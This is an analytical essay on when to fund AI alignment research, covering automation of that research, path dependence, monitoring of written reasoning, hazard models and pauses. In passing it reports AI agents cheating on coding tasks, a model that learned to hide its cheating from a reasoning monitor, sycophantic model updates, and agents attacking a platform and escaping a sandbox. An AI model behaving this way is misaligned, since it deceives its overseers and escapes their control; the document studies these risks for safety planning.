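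If they are right, a late programme could appear to have caught up when it had not. It might produce more papers, more experiments and better benchmark scores than steady funding would have, yet leave the risk higher because developers trusted a wrong conclusion.

### The case for trying anyway

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Joe Carlsmith acknowledges most of these problems but still recommends trying very hard to automate the research. Making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of work, and there may be little time to do it once AI systems speed up capability research. Human researchers are too few and too slow to keep up unless the problem is easy or companies hold back capability progress for a long time.

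Carlsmith also argues that people can first build an AI system that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, then use it to help align a superintelligence. Building this system should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence directly, and is probably much easier. He expects that any AI capable of escaping human control would also be capable of research at this level. If so, somebody should have access to such systems for at least a short time before the greatest danger.

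He is more optimistic about automating empirical alignment research than conceptual research, because experiments make the results easier to check. He proposes automating the empirical work first and using it to improve how people check conceptual work. For example, AI systems could run thousands of experiments to find which forms of debate help people spot errors that researchers have deliberately inserted into an argument. Researchers could also keep recent results in a specialised science out of a model's training data, then test whether people who don't know that science can use the model to reach the right answers.

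This plan for automation succeeds only if people can evaluate the research well enough, including the parts that experiments cannot settle. The AI systems must not be scheming, or people must find a way to get safe and useful work from them even if they are. Carlsmith finds relying on scheming AIs frightening and thinks it should be temporary at most. Developers must also provide enough time, data, staff and compute.

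The August study supports the first part of his plan, since agents made progress on empirical problems that had good tests. It provides much less evidence about whether their work can make conceptual research trustworthy. Bowkis and colleagues could accept the plan and still doubt that success on measurable problems will carry over to conceptual research.

Neglecting alignment research early leaves less data for automating it later. Carlsmith notes that alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts who can give feedback, and that developers may need both to train AI systems to do this research.

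### The race with capability research

Even excellent automated researchers might not help alignment catch up, because companies can use the same agents for capability research. Suppose alignment needs another $W$ years of work at the present pace, and dangerous systems are $D$ years away. If agents make alignment research $a$ times faster and capability research $c$ times faster, alignment finishes in time only if

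$$\frac{W}{a} \le \frac{D}{c}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{a}{c} \ge \frac{W}{D}$$

Suppose $W$ is 5 years and $D$ is 10, so that without agents, alignment would finish five years early. Agents then make everything except human checking 100 times faster in both fields. If checking was 20% of alignment work and 5% of capability work, alignment research becomes 4.8 times faster and capability research 16.8 times faster. Alignment now takes about 12.5 months, but dangerous systems arrive in about 7, so the agents cause alignment to miss a deadline it would otherwise have met.

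In this example, doubling the speed of the alignment agents would save only about a week. Doubling the speed of checking, perhaps by hiring and training twice as many reviewers, would cut the time to 6.5 months, just enough to meet the deadline. The percentages are invented, but the example shows why the ease of checking can matter more than the number of agents.

Capability research is probably easier to check than alignment research, because developers can often train a model, measure its performance on a benchmark and try again. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that companies can ultimately judge capability by revenue, while alignment depends on human judgement that may be wrong. The reader also notes that developers can restart a failed capability project but may be unable to start over after a serious alignment failure. Chen and colleagues warn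 that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on it is harder to get.

The difference may be smaller than in the example. Capability research also involves vague judgements, such as which experiment to run next, and agents cheat on its coding tasks too. Carlsmith expects companies to work hard on these problems because automating science and business would be so profitable. Alignment researchers could then use the solutions without having to fund them. However, he worries that companies might automate capability research first and solve the harder checking problems too late.

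The division of compute matters more when experiments are the bottleneck. At the 6% share that Anthropic estimated for safety, other research gets about 16 chip-hours for every one that safety gets. Better agents alone would not change that ratio, and if a company gave every team the same agents, alignment would probably stay as far behind as before. A late effort has to get a larger share of the chips, slow capability research, or find alignment work that needs few chips.

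### What people have to supply first

The 2026 studies depended heavily on earlier human work. In the April study, the measure of success came from the weak-to-strong experiments that OpenAI's Superalignment team published in 2023. In the August study, agents used public benchmarks that other researchers had built. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark. They also found that improving a model on only one benchmark did not produce a general improvement, so a late programme needs several good tests for each failure. The agents would have had no score to improve for a failure that nobody has learned to measure.

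The agents also used earlier methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals built on an approach published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%, although they ran each version only once. These results fit the view that AI labour multiplies earlier human work, at least in part. A field with fewer published methods and tests would probably get less from the same agents.

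In another experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether agents could build the missing benchmarks themselves by asking Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to create difficult tests of AI research ability. Without human help, it produced a test that was too easy to be of much use for finding a strong model's weaknesses. Claude Opus 5, which had played no part in making the test, scored 98 out of 100.

People then helped the agent create a test of whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. Claude Opus 5 scored 83 on the version made when a person gave the agent one sentence about what to measure, and 66 on the version made when people supplied detailed instructions and selected the source material. Each version had only ten tasks, and a harder test is not always a better one, though AI judges checked both for errors and usefulness. The result still suggests that agents need more help deciding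 what to measure than improving a score.

This may explain why human ideas did not help in the August study. People had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks, which may have been their most valuable contribution. Late funding could pay for many people to build benchmarks at once, and agents could do much of the coding. But someone would still have to know which behaviours matter and whether a test measures them.

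Reviewers are harder to add quickly than AI agents. Automated research could replace some trainees, but it creates more work for the senior people who would have supervised them and who now have to judge its results. Early funding therefore yields more than papers, because some of the researchers it supports will later be able to check what agents produce.

Researchers can also make later automation easier by keeping good records. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes, code and meeting records from completed research projects and testing how well they continue the work. If a model has not seen a project's results in training, researchers can compare its conclusions with what people found. A field that has completed few projects has few such records.

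## Early choices that are costly to reverse

AI agents can quickly add to a field's knowledge, but they start from systems, methods and rules that people have already chosen. If some of those choices were bad, a late programme has to undo them as well as do the research that was missed. Economists who study path dependence have asked how long such choices last, and why.

### Why an early option can keep its lead

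The best-known example is the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) traced the QWERTY layout to an inventor's attempts around 1870 to stop the metal arms of his machine from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, Americans owned only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and rival designs soon avoided jamming. But when touch typing appeared later that decade, people learned it on QWERTY machines. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because most typists could use them, which led more typists to choose QWERTY. By 1905 the main makers of rival machines were offering QWERTY too.

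David gives three conditions for this kind of lock-in. The parts of a system must fit together, as typists and keyboards do. The system must become cheaper to use as more people adopt it. And some of the investment must be hard to reverse, as the typists' training was. Typists could not easily relearn a keyboard, but manufacturers could cheaply rearrange one, so they adapted the machines to the typists.

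*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) studis technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In one example, the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A or 4 from technology B. A's payoff rises by 1 for every ten people who adopt it, and B's rises by 3. If people compare only current payoffs, everyone chooses A and B never improves, even though 100 adopters would get a total of 1,750 from B and 1,450 from A.

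A funder could pay people to choose B until it became the better choice. If nobody has adopted A yet, the first ten people need 6 each and the next ten need 3 each, for a total of 90. The longer the funder waits, the better A becomes and the more the same change costs:

| People who have already adopted A | A's payoff | Total subsidy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 50 | 15 | 260 |
| 100 | 20 | 510 |

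In the research production function, the order of busy and quiet years did not affect the final stock of knowledge. Order matters here because people choose between two options, and each choice changes what the next person is offered.

### How often people get stuck with a worse option

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), accept that early choices have lasting effects and that people often regret choices that were sensible given what they knew. They doubt that markets often stay with an option known to be worse when switching would be worth the cost. If someone owns the better option, for instance through a patent, the owner can subsidize early adopters and recover the money later. In Arthur's example, a subsidy of 90 would make the 100 adopters 300 better off as a group, and the owner could charge for some of that gain.

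Their main case is the video recorder, where an early lead did not protect a product that customers liked less. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS machines went on sale there in the summer of 1977 with four hours of recording time, compared with Betamax's two, and were outselling it within months. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

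Liebowitz and Margolis also reject the keyboard story. In *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay (2013) argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants were efficient solutions to the problems of their time. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David (1997) replied to Liebowitz and Margolis that their classification of path dependence is of little use to historians and can mislead policymakers.

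This dispute matters less for late investment than for economics. Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether anyone could have chosen better at the time, but a late funder has to pay for the switch either way. Suppose developers adopted a model design for good reasons and researchers later found it hard to inspect. Replacing the design would cost just as much as if choosing it had been an avoidable mistake.

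The market remedy Margolis and Liebowitz propose, in which a company covers the early losses of a better technology, is weaker when the benefit is safety. The makers of VHS could sell longer recording times to the people who wanted them. A developer who gives up some capability for a design that is easier to inspect mostly protects people who pay it nothing, so it has less reason to cover the early losses. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limited their doubts about harmful lock-in to private markets and wrote that less was known about other settings.

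### Clean and dirty car patents

Research on cars provides better data than keyboards or video recorders do. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues classed patents on internal combustion engines as dirty and patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean. To leave out minor inventions, they counted only inventions that the owner had patented in Europe, Japan and the United States. This gave them 18,652 dirty and 6,419 clean patents from 1978 to 2005.

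They then followed 3,412 firms and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005. For each, they estimated how the number of new patents depended on its own past patents, other firms' patents in the countries where its inventors worked, and fuel prices in its likely markets. The table gives the change in new patents associated with a 10% increase in each factor.

| 10% increase in | New clean patents | New dirty patents |
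|---|---|---|
| Own past clean patents | +3.1% | No clear change |
| Own past dirty patents | +1.4% | +5.6% |
| Others' clean patents | +2.7% | −0.9% |
| Others' dirty patents | −1.7% | +1.5% |
| Fuel price | +9.7% | −5.7% |

A firm's history clearly predicts its direction, but on these estimates the influence of that history fades. Other things being equal, a firm with ten times as many past dirty patents as another would produce only about 3.6 times as many new ones, so its relative lead would shrink. This conclusion depends on the statistical method. In a check on data from 1991 onwards, 1% more past dirty patents was associated with 0.52% more new ones under the method Aghion and colleagues preferred, and 1.14% more under another. A figure above 1% would mean that leads grow. They preferred their method because it fitted the data best overall.

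The study accounts for permanent differences between firms, but a firm that changes its strategy may file more clean patents for several years in a row because of the new strategy rather than its earlier patents. Some of the apparent effect of a firm's patent history could therefore be due to management decisions.

Aghion and colleagues also ran simulations in which, with fuel prices fixed at their 2005 level, the stock of clean knowledge overtook the dirty stock only well after 2030. A permanent 40% price rise brought the date forward to 2020. When they removed the influence of past patents, the gap between clean and dirty was narrower at unchanged prices, but the price rise also had much less effect. Path dependence makes a change of direction harder to start but then helps sustain it, because each clean patent encourages more. A late push may achieve little if it is too weak to get through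 the early stage.

### Why waiting makes the change longer

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models how delay raises the cost of redirecting research. In each period, researchers choose whether to improve clean or dirty technology, and they build on past advances in the sector they choose. The more advanced sector offers a better starting point and a larger market, but the less advanced sector's products sell at a higher price. If clean and dirty products are close substitutes, the advanced sector's advantages outweigh the higher price, and all researchers choose that sector.

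Leaving aside the effect of the latest improvements, clean research is as profitable relative to dirty research as

$$\frac{\Pi_c}{\Pi_d} \approx \frac{\eta_c}{\eta_d}\left(\frac{A_c}{A_d}\right)^{m}$$

Here $A_c$ and $A_d$ are the levels of clean and dirty technology, and $\eta_c$ and $\eta_d$ are the chances that a clean or dirty research project succeeds. The exponent $m$ is larger when the products are closer substitutes. If $m$ is 2, the chances of success are equal, and dirty technology is twice as advanced, then clean research is a quarter as profitable as dirty research, so nobody does it and the gap grows.

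When clean technology lags behind dirty technology, a government can subsidise clean research until the clean sector catches up, after which researchers stay there without a subsidy. Suppose only the sector with the researchers improves, by 2% a year. Closing a twofold gap then takes about 35 years. If the government waits 20 years before starting, the gap grows to almost threefold and the subsidy has to last about 55 years, so the clean sector catches up 40 years later than it would have without the delay.

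Acemoglu and colleagues measure the short-run cost of switching by how long the economy needs, after the switch, to grow as much as dirty research would have made it grow in one period. If $G$ is the gap $A_d/A_c$ and both sectors can improve at the rate $g$, this time is

$$T = \frac{\ln\left(\left[(1+g)^m - 1\right]G^m + 1\right)}{m\,\ln(1+g)}$$

rounded up to a whole period. In the example, $T$ is four years if the government acts immediately and eight years if it waits for 20. The cost also rises faster with the gap when the products are closer substitutes, because improving the backward one does little for the economy until it overtakes the other.

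The model fits a choice between two AI designs fairly well, since a design that is easy to inspect and one that is not can do the same job for a customer. It fits the balance between alignment and capability research less well, because a company needs an AI system that is capable and follows instructions, which makes the two kinds of research partly complements. When the two sectors are complements, the model predicts that researchers will move to the one that is behind. Companies do have an incentive to move researchers to alignment when it lags in ways that customers notice, but the incentive is much weaker for hidden goals that no customer has seen.

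### Nuclear reactors

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that sustain the reaction. The economist Robin Cowan published a history in 1990 of how this design became dominant. The US Navy had chosen it for submarines, which need compact reactors. The first large civilian plant in the United States, which opened in 1957, came out of the naval programme. In the 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete plants at fixed prices and accepted losses to win customers. Each plant gave engineers more experience, which made the next one less risky to order. France, which had developed its own gas-cooled reactors, switched to light water around 1970.

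Cowan argued that light-water reactors may not have been the best design for power stations, and that they were too far ahead by the time their rivals were ready. This is hard to prove. Liebowitz and Margolis, discussing electric cars, point out that nobody can know how good those cars would be by now if engineers had worked on them since 1900 instead of on petrol engines. The gas-cooled plants that utilities built often had expensive problems, so the rivals may have been worse than their designs suggested. Canada kept its own heavy-water design, so the American lead in light water did not force every country to follow.

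Liebowitz and Margolis also describe a later model by Cowan, in which each trial of a technology both improves it and reduces uncertainty about how good it is. An untried option then falls behind both because it is less developed and because buyers know less about it. Similarly, alignment researchers learn most about the designs that companies already use, so an unfamiliar design may look riskier even if it would be easier to make safe. Small early trials of alternative designs would give a later funder better information about which ones to support.

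### Researchers and what they know

Early choices in alignment could persist through what researchers know and teach, the methods and designs built into AI systems, or company rules, standards and laws.

A research topic's popularity can reinforce itself. Interpretability, for example, has far more published papers than control. A student who wants to work on interpretability can find supervisors, software and colleagues much more easily than one who wants to work on control. More students then choose interpretability, and some of them become supervisors.

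Growth makes it easier to change how researchers are divided among topics. At its recent rate, the field doubles in less than four years, so newcomers soon make up half of it even if nobody leaves. A topic that has 2% of the researchers today and attracts 20% of the newcomers would have 11% of the field after one doubling. Funders can influence which topics newcomers choose, although a topic may have too few supervisors to train that many.

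Knowledge itself causes little lock-in, because a field can learn about control without losing what it knows about interpretability. Lock-in comes mainly from experienced people, who may have spent ten years on a method and have good reason to continue with it, just as typists had reason to keep the keyboard layout they had learned.

### Reasoning that people can read

Leading language models write out their reasoning before they answer. People or other AI systems can read this chain of thought for signs that a model is planning to cheat or deceive. Developers got this chance mostly by luck, since they had adopted written reasoning to improve the answers.

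In July 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues, from several AI companies and research institutes, called the chance to monitor AI models' written reasoning a new and fragile opportunity. They argued that on sufficiently hard problems, transformer models have to use the written text as working memory, so some of their reasoning must appear in words. But developers could easily lose this opportunity. Training that rewards only correct answers may let the text drift away from ordinary language. Training that rewards reasoning for looking harmless may teach a model to leave out what it is really doing. Developers might also adopt designs that reason in long lists of numbers instead of words.

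In one experiment, OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. The model kept cheating but revealed the intention less often. OpenAI later reported, in September 2026, that its models had become harder to monitor.

For now, path dependence helps to keep AI models' reasoning readable. Companies have built training methods, monitors and tests around written reasoning, and they would have to replace some of these if they abandoned it. But a company that switches to a more efficient unreadable design keeps most of the profit, while other people bear much of the added risk. Switching back would be harder. Suppose developers stop improving the readable design and the unreadable one gets 10% better with each generation of models. A company that went back after three generations would lose about 25% of its models' performance, and after six generations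 about 44%.

Research on readability is therefore more valuable while developers still use the readable design. Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers measure how well monitors can follow a model's reasoning and consider the results when deciding how to train it. Such tests cost little compared with training a leading model. A funder who pays for them after the industry has switched would learn how much readability had been lost, but would still have to persuade companies to accept worse models.

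### The case that AI changes too fast for lock-in

AI companies replace their models within months, whereas a nuclear plant can run for 40 years or more and a car stays on the road for over a decade. The 2026 studies of automated AI research, for example, used three versions of Claude Opus. If developers can adopt a better method with each new model, researchers who start late may only have to wait for the next one.

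Training methods have also spread quickly. OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length, o1, in September 2024, and within about a year most of its main competitors had similar models. A safety method that cost little and made models more useful could probably spread as fast. Technical lock-in therefore looks much weaker in AI than in cars or reactors.

But a model's design can outlast the model. Nearly all leading language models are still transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and chip makers and programmers have spent years making it run efficiently. According to *Path Dependence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of economic history, a railway track gauge also easily outlasts any individual piece of equipment that uses it. New lines nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when engineers preferred another.

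The transformer may have lasted because it is the best design anyone has found, so its long life doesn't prove harmful lock-in. Lock-in would be harmful only if companies rejected a safer design because they had invested so much in the transformer, and nobody has yet demonstrated such a design. On present evidence, particular training methods are easy to replace, while the basic design is probably harder to change, and it is unclear whether it needs to be.

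### Rules and standards

David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, gives reasons why organisations and conventions last. Shared experience lets people predict what others will do, so they can coordinate without anyone directing them. An organisation's communication channels and codes also resemble durable equipment. People have to learn these channels and codes, which are useful only if others use them too.

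Company rules seem to be the least durable kind of institution in AI. OpenAI broadened its promise of 20% of its compute within about a year of making it. A company's leaders can change such a rule in a day, whether to correct a bad rule or abandon a good one.

Laws and shared standards are harder to change. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to train it. The European Commission can update the threshold, but companies and auditors are building procedures around training compute. If researchers find a much better measure of danger, many of them will have to change those procedures at the same time. Late funding could pay for the research to find such a measure, but it could not make legislators or standards bodies adopt the result.

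This persistence would be useful if the early rules were good. For instance, a legal duty to keep records of how models behave would continue to produce data even if funders lost interest in alignment for years. A field that neglects institutions early can therefore lack the protection of good rules as well as be left with bad ones.

Laws and shared standards are probably the most persistent of these early choices, because changing them requires agreement from many people, some of whom gain nothing from the change. Experienced researchers' habits and the basic design of models probably come next, and particular training methods are probably the least persistent. This ranking is based mostly on comparisons with other fields, since nobody seems to have measured how long such choices persist in alignment.

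### How to measure persistence

Researchers could repeat the car study with alignment papers. They would sort each laboratory's papers by topic and estimate how strongly its past papers on a topic predict its new ones. They could use grants for particular topics in place of fuel prices to estimate how much money it takes to change a laboratory's direction. If 1% more past papers on a topic predicted more than 1% more new ones, early imbalances would tend to grow.

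For methods and rules, the simplest measure is how many survive. If a share $s$ of them remains in use from one year to the next, half are gone after

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln s}$$

years. Training methods with a yearly survival rate of 70% would have a half-life of about two years, and legal rules with a rate of 95% would have one of about 13.5 years. Developers' published reports on their models contain some of the necessary data, although companies keep many details of training secret.

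A design choice may last because it is good or because it is hard to change, and the fact that it lasted doesn't show which. For readable reasoning, researchers could measure how hard it is to change back. Each year, they could train small models with readable and unreadable designs to the same level of ability and compare how much compute each needed. If the extra compute needed for the readable design grew each year, a company that had abandoned it would find it increasingly hard to return.

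## Deadlines, irreversible harm and slowing development

A late research programme might recover all the missing knowledge and replace every bad design, but people would still have faced extra danger in the years before it. How much that matters depends on when the danger came.

### Recovered knowledge and total risk

Adding up the hazards of successive months gives the cumulative hazard $H$. The chance of a catastrophe over the whole period is then

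$$P = 1 - e^{-H}$$

With a hazard of 1% a month for 24 months, $H$ is 0.24 and $P$ is 21.3%. Steady research that halves the hazard from the start lowers $P$ to 11.3%. Late research that halves it from month 12 lowers $P$ only to 16.5%, even though the hazard is the same under both programmes from then on. To match the steady programme, the late one would have to remove the hazard completely from month 12.

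Late research does much better if the danger comes late too. The table compares the even hazard with one that is 0.1% a month in the first year and 1.9% a month in the second.

| Research | Chance of catastrophe, even hazard | Chance of catastrophe, late hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Has no effect | 21.3% | 21.3% |
| Halves the hazard from the start | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| Halves it from month 12 | 16.5% | 11.8% |
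| Quarters it from month 12 | 13.9% | 6.7% |

More generally, suppose steady research would have cut the hazard to a share $r$ of its original level throughout, and a share $f$ of the original danger comes before late research takes effect. To do as well overall, late research must cut the remaining hazard to

$$\frac{r-f}{1-f}$$

of its original level. In the late-hazard column $f$ is only 5%, so a late programme has to cut the hazard to 47% where a steady one would have cut it to 50%. If $f$ is larger than $r$, no amount of late research can meet the standard of equal harm.

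Nobody knows the value of $f$ for AI. Many researchers expect the worst danger to come from systems more capable than today's, which would mean $f$ is still small. But $f$ keeps growing while a late programme hires and trains its staff, and it grows fastest when AI capability is growing fastest.

### Harms that nobody can undo

The clearest irreversible harm is a permanent loss of human control over AI, because people could no longer correct or stop the system. Deaths are irreversible too, even if people keep control.

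Releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, is irreversible in a narrower sense, because the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Anyone with a copy can run it privately and train it to drop its safeguards. Better alignment research cannot undo this, but it can make the next release safer and may help people defend themselves against the old model. The harm depends on what the model can do. Releasing a weak one may do little damage, and it gives outside researchers something to study.

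A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, within days of releasing it. Even an escape may be reversible. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, but people were able to contain them. A more capable system that copied itself widely before anyone noticed might be impossible to contain.

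### Why waiting can be valuable, and so can starting

When a choice is irreversible, it can pay to keep it open until more information arrives. Economists call this benefit option value.

Suppose a company would gain 10 from releasing a model's weights now, but there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous and releasing it would cause a harm of 40. Releasing it now is worth 2 on average. If the company tests the model for a year first, the gain falls to 9, but it learns whether the model is dangerous and can keep a dangerous one private. Waiting is then worth 7.2 on average, so the company would give up a better option by releasing the model now, even though the release has a positive average value.

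This argument can also favour early action. A field cannot expand quickly in a crisis without experienced people to lead the newcomers. Suppose a small team costs 1 to maintain, and there is a 30% chance of a crisis in which it would be worth 10. The team's expected value is then 3, which is 2 more than it costs. A funder who saves the money can still spend it later, but gives up the option of having an experienced team if a crisis comes.

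### How fast should donors spend?

Every year, donors choose between spending money on AI safety now and investing it so that it can pay for more research later. Two attempts to calculate the best spending rate produced very different answers.

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled a single funder with $4 billion who wants only to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well. AGI is AI that can do roughly everything people can. The funder pays for research and for influence over how companies develop AI. Cook and Corlouer concluded that donors should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that donors were actually spending at most 3%.

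If AGI is likely by around 2030, the funder in the model spends about 25% a year on an easy safety problem and 35% on a hard one. If AGI is likely only by around 2050, the funder spends more on the easy problem, about 15% a year compared with 5% on the hard one. The order reverses because the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so early progress achieves little until the field approaches the steep middle part. A funder with plenty of time and a hard problem can save until it has enough money to reach that part.

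Cook and Corlouer also allowed for a "fire alarm", a warning shortly before AGI arrives that lets the funder spend some of its savings. A six-month warning, in which the funder spends 10% of its money, made the outcome 36% better by their measure. It also raised the best rate of early spending, possibly because last-minute money is most useful to a field that is already fairly well prepared.

The lower rates come from Michael Dickens's essay *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*. The recommended spending rate in his model is at most about 3% a year if there is an even chance of AGI by 2050, and 5% a year for the next decade if the median date is ten years away. Cook and Corlouer recommend roughly five to seven times as much when AGI is that close, so different timelines can't explain the gap.

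A more important difference is the value of leftover money. In Dickens's model, a funder who survives the arrival of AGI can spend any remaining capital on other good things. Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about success, so leftover money has no value. An earlier draft of Dickens's model also gave it no value, and the best strategy was then to spend much faster, in some conditions everything at once.

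They also assumed that the funder's capital would grow by 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5% within a decade. A funder that expects to be much richer soon can spend more of its money now, and they found that slower growth lowers the best spending rate. The effect of crowding is less clear, because it makes a last-minute rush expensive but also limits how much a funder can usefully spend this year. Dickens assumes that money turns into research instantly at any scale, which makes late spending look easier than it is.

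When a reader asked about saving up labour instead of money, Dickens worked through a rough example. He assumed that the field had 1% of the workers it needed, that recruiting and training returned 20% a year, and that the median date of AGI was 2050. Under these assumptions, the model assigned everyone to building the field until 2050 and moved some of them to research only afterwards. This is an extreme version of Ord's advice to put growth first, and it would leave no research finished if AGI came in 2040.

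### How knowledge lowers later danger

The spending models ask whether researchers know enough on the day AGI arrives. They leave out the danger along the way, which is central to Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In that paper the monthly hazard is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

where $F$ is the capability of the best model, $\dot F$ is how fast it is rising, and $S$ is safety knowledge. The term $h(F)$ is the danger of having a model of that capability in the world, which adds up for as long as people keep it. The term $k(F)\,\dot F$ is the danger of training something stronger. Each extra 0.69 of knowledge halves both, for the present model and for every later one.

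The 18-month period in Gan's scenario begins when AI automates software engineering and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at almost everything. Without a slowdown, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months.

A pause in capability research gives the laboratory time to learn, but people remain exposed to the model it already has. The value of one month's pause is

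$$v = mA - w$$

where $m$ is the knowledge gained in the month, $A$ is the cumulative hazard still to come and $w$ is the hazard of standing still. At the beginning $A$ is 1.386 and $w$ is only 0.002, so even slow learning pays. Later $A$ shrinks and $w$ rises. If safety research keeps its usual 5% of compute, pausing does more harm than good from month 15.9 on.

The effect of a pause depends heavily on what the laboratory does with the chips it frees from capability research. If they all go to customers, a one-month pause at the start removes about 0.06 of cumulative hazard. If they go to safety research, it removes 0.255, over four times as much. An immediate 12-month pause that moves the chips to safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

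Gan then looks for conditions under which a later pause would be better. Tripling the productivity of safety research by the end of the period is not enough. Assuming that half of the early knowledge becomes useless for stronger models also makes no useful difference on its own. With both changes, the best pause starts at month 9.2 and leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. The advantage of waiting is small even then, because the laboratory gives up protection while it waits.

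A regulator might also want to limit the hazard in each month. In the scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit Gan considers would allow, so researchers must halve its danger almost six times. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. The original schedule plus a year's delay allows 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the limit and this extended schedule. Money cannot shorten this minimum either, because the laboratory is already using all its chips.

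In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan also works out how much a laboratory can reduce the risk of catastrophe without slowing down. Taking compute from customers and using more of it for safety early in the period lowers the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Early safety research protects for longer, and customers lose less by giving up compute while the models are still weaker. The advantage of starting early can disappear if safety research becomes more productive quickly enough.

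These numbers cannot show that pauses work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that the risk is 75% and that a strict safety regime would lower it to about 40%. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to produce the 40%, so the power of an early pause is largely assumed. Gan calls the magnitudes "judgments, not estimates", and cites surveys of AI researchers that give median risks of only 5% to 10%, though over different periods. The models do show which facts would favour an early or a late pause.

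### Bostrom's case for hurrying first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom recommends almost the opposite order. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks aligned superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, so delay would also lead to deaths.

His simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing. Under these assumptions, launching it immediately raises average life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

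If safety research lowers this chance over time, it can be better to wait. In his basic model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

$$P^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

where $m_0$ is the present yearly death rate (1/40), $m_1$ is the rate after success (1/1,400), and $r$ is the rate at which research reduces the risk. Take a starting risk of 50%. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the formula recommends waiting about nine years and then accepting a risk of 19%. If it removes 90% a year, the wait is less than two years. If it removes only 1%, the formula recommends launching at once, because waiting achieves too little.

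Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up sharply once people have built the system and can study it, which he calls a safety windfall. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly rapid progress, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. For many settings of his model, the best plan is what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely.

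He also gives the late pause an option value, since researchers can use what they learn during it to decide when to launch. In one version, the system's risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1%, 99% or any of five levels in between. Researchers run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its risk. The average risk is 50% before the test, about 20% after a pass and about 80% after a failure, not counting any improvement to the system itself. The best plan is then to launch sooner after passes and later after failures.

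Bostrom and Gan disagree partly about what counts as a loss. Bostrom considers only people alive today, and notes that someone who also counts future generations could favour very long delays. Gan looks at the chance of catastrophe and limits the delay mainly because a rival might catch up.

In Bostrom's basic model, catastrophe can happen only at launch, so researchers can safely study a finished system for as long as they like. In Gan's model, a dangerous system puts the laboratory at risk as soon as it exists. The OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox in 2026 was unreleased, which supports Gan on this point. A late pause is safest if developers can contain the system while they study it, so they need good security and experienced staff before the pause begins.

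### Slowing down to regain time

Slowing capability research postpones the deadline. With $\lambda$ at 0.75, the late field that needed 635 people to do 20 years of work in five years would need about 500 if a slowdown added one year, and about 405 if it added two. The extra time also helps with training supervisors and with work that must be done in sequence.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued, in Gan's summary, that slowing capability gains could give alignment, interpretability and testing another year or two. A month earlier the AI Futures Project had listed several ways to slow down, including a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for safety and for customers, and a limit of 1% a month on the existential risk from each company. Even under that limit, if three companies all stayed exactly at 1% for 18 months, the chance of an existential catastrophe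 would be about 42%.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposes federal laws requiring companies to assess risks before each new training run, accept outside audits and give independent assessors the same access as an employee. He also wants the law to limit how fast AI improves itself and how fast the most powerful models advance.

UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, the Chinese edition of a report on the essay, describes two waiting periods he proposes. For 14 days after training a model, a company could use it for safety but not for capability research. For an initial 60 to 90 days, the company could not use a much stronger model to improve the next one, with limited exceptions for safety work.

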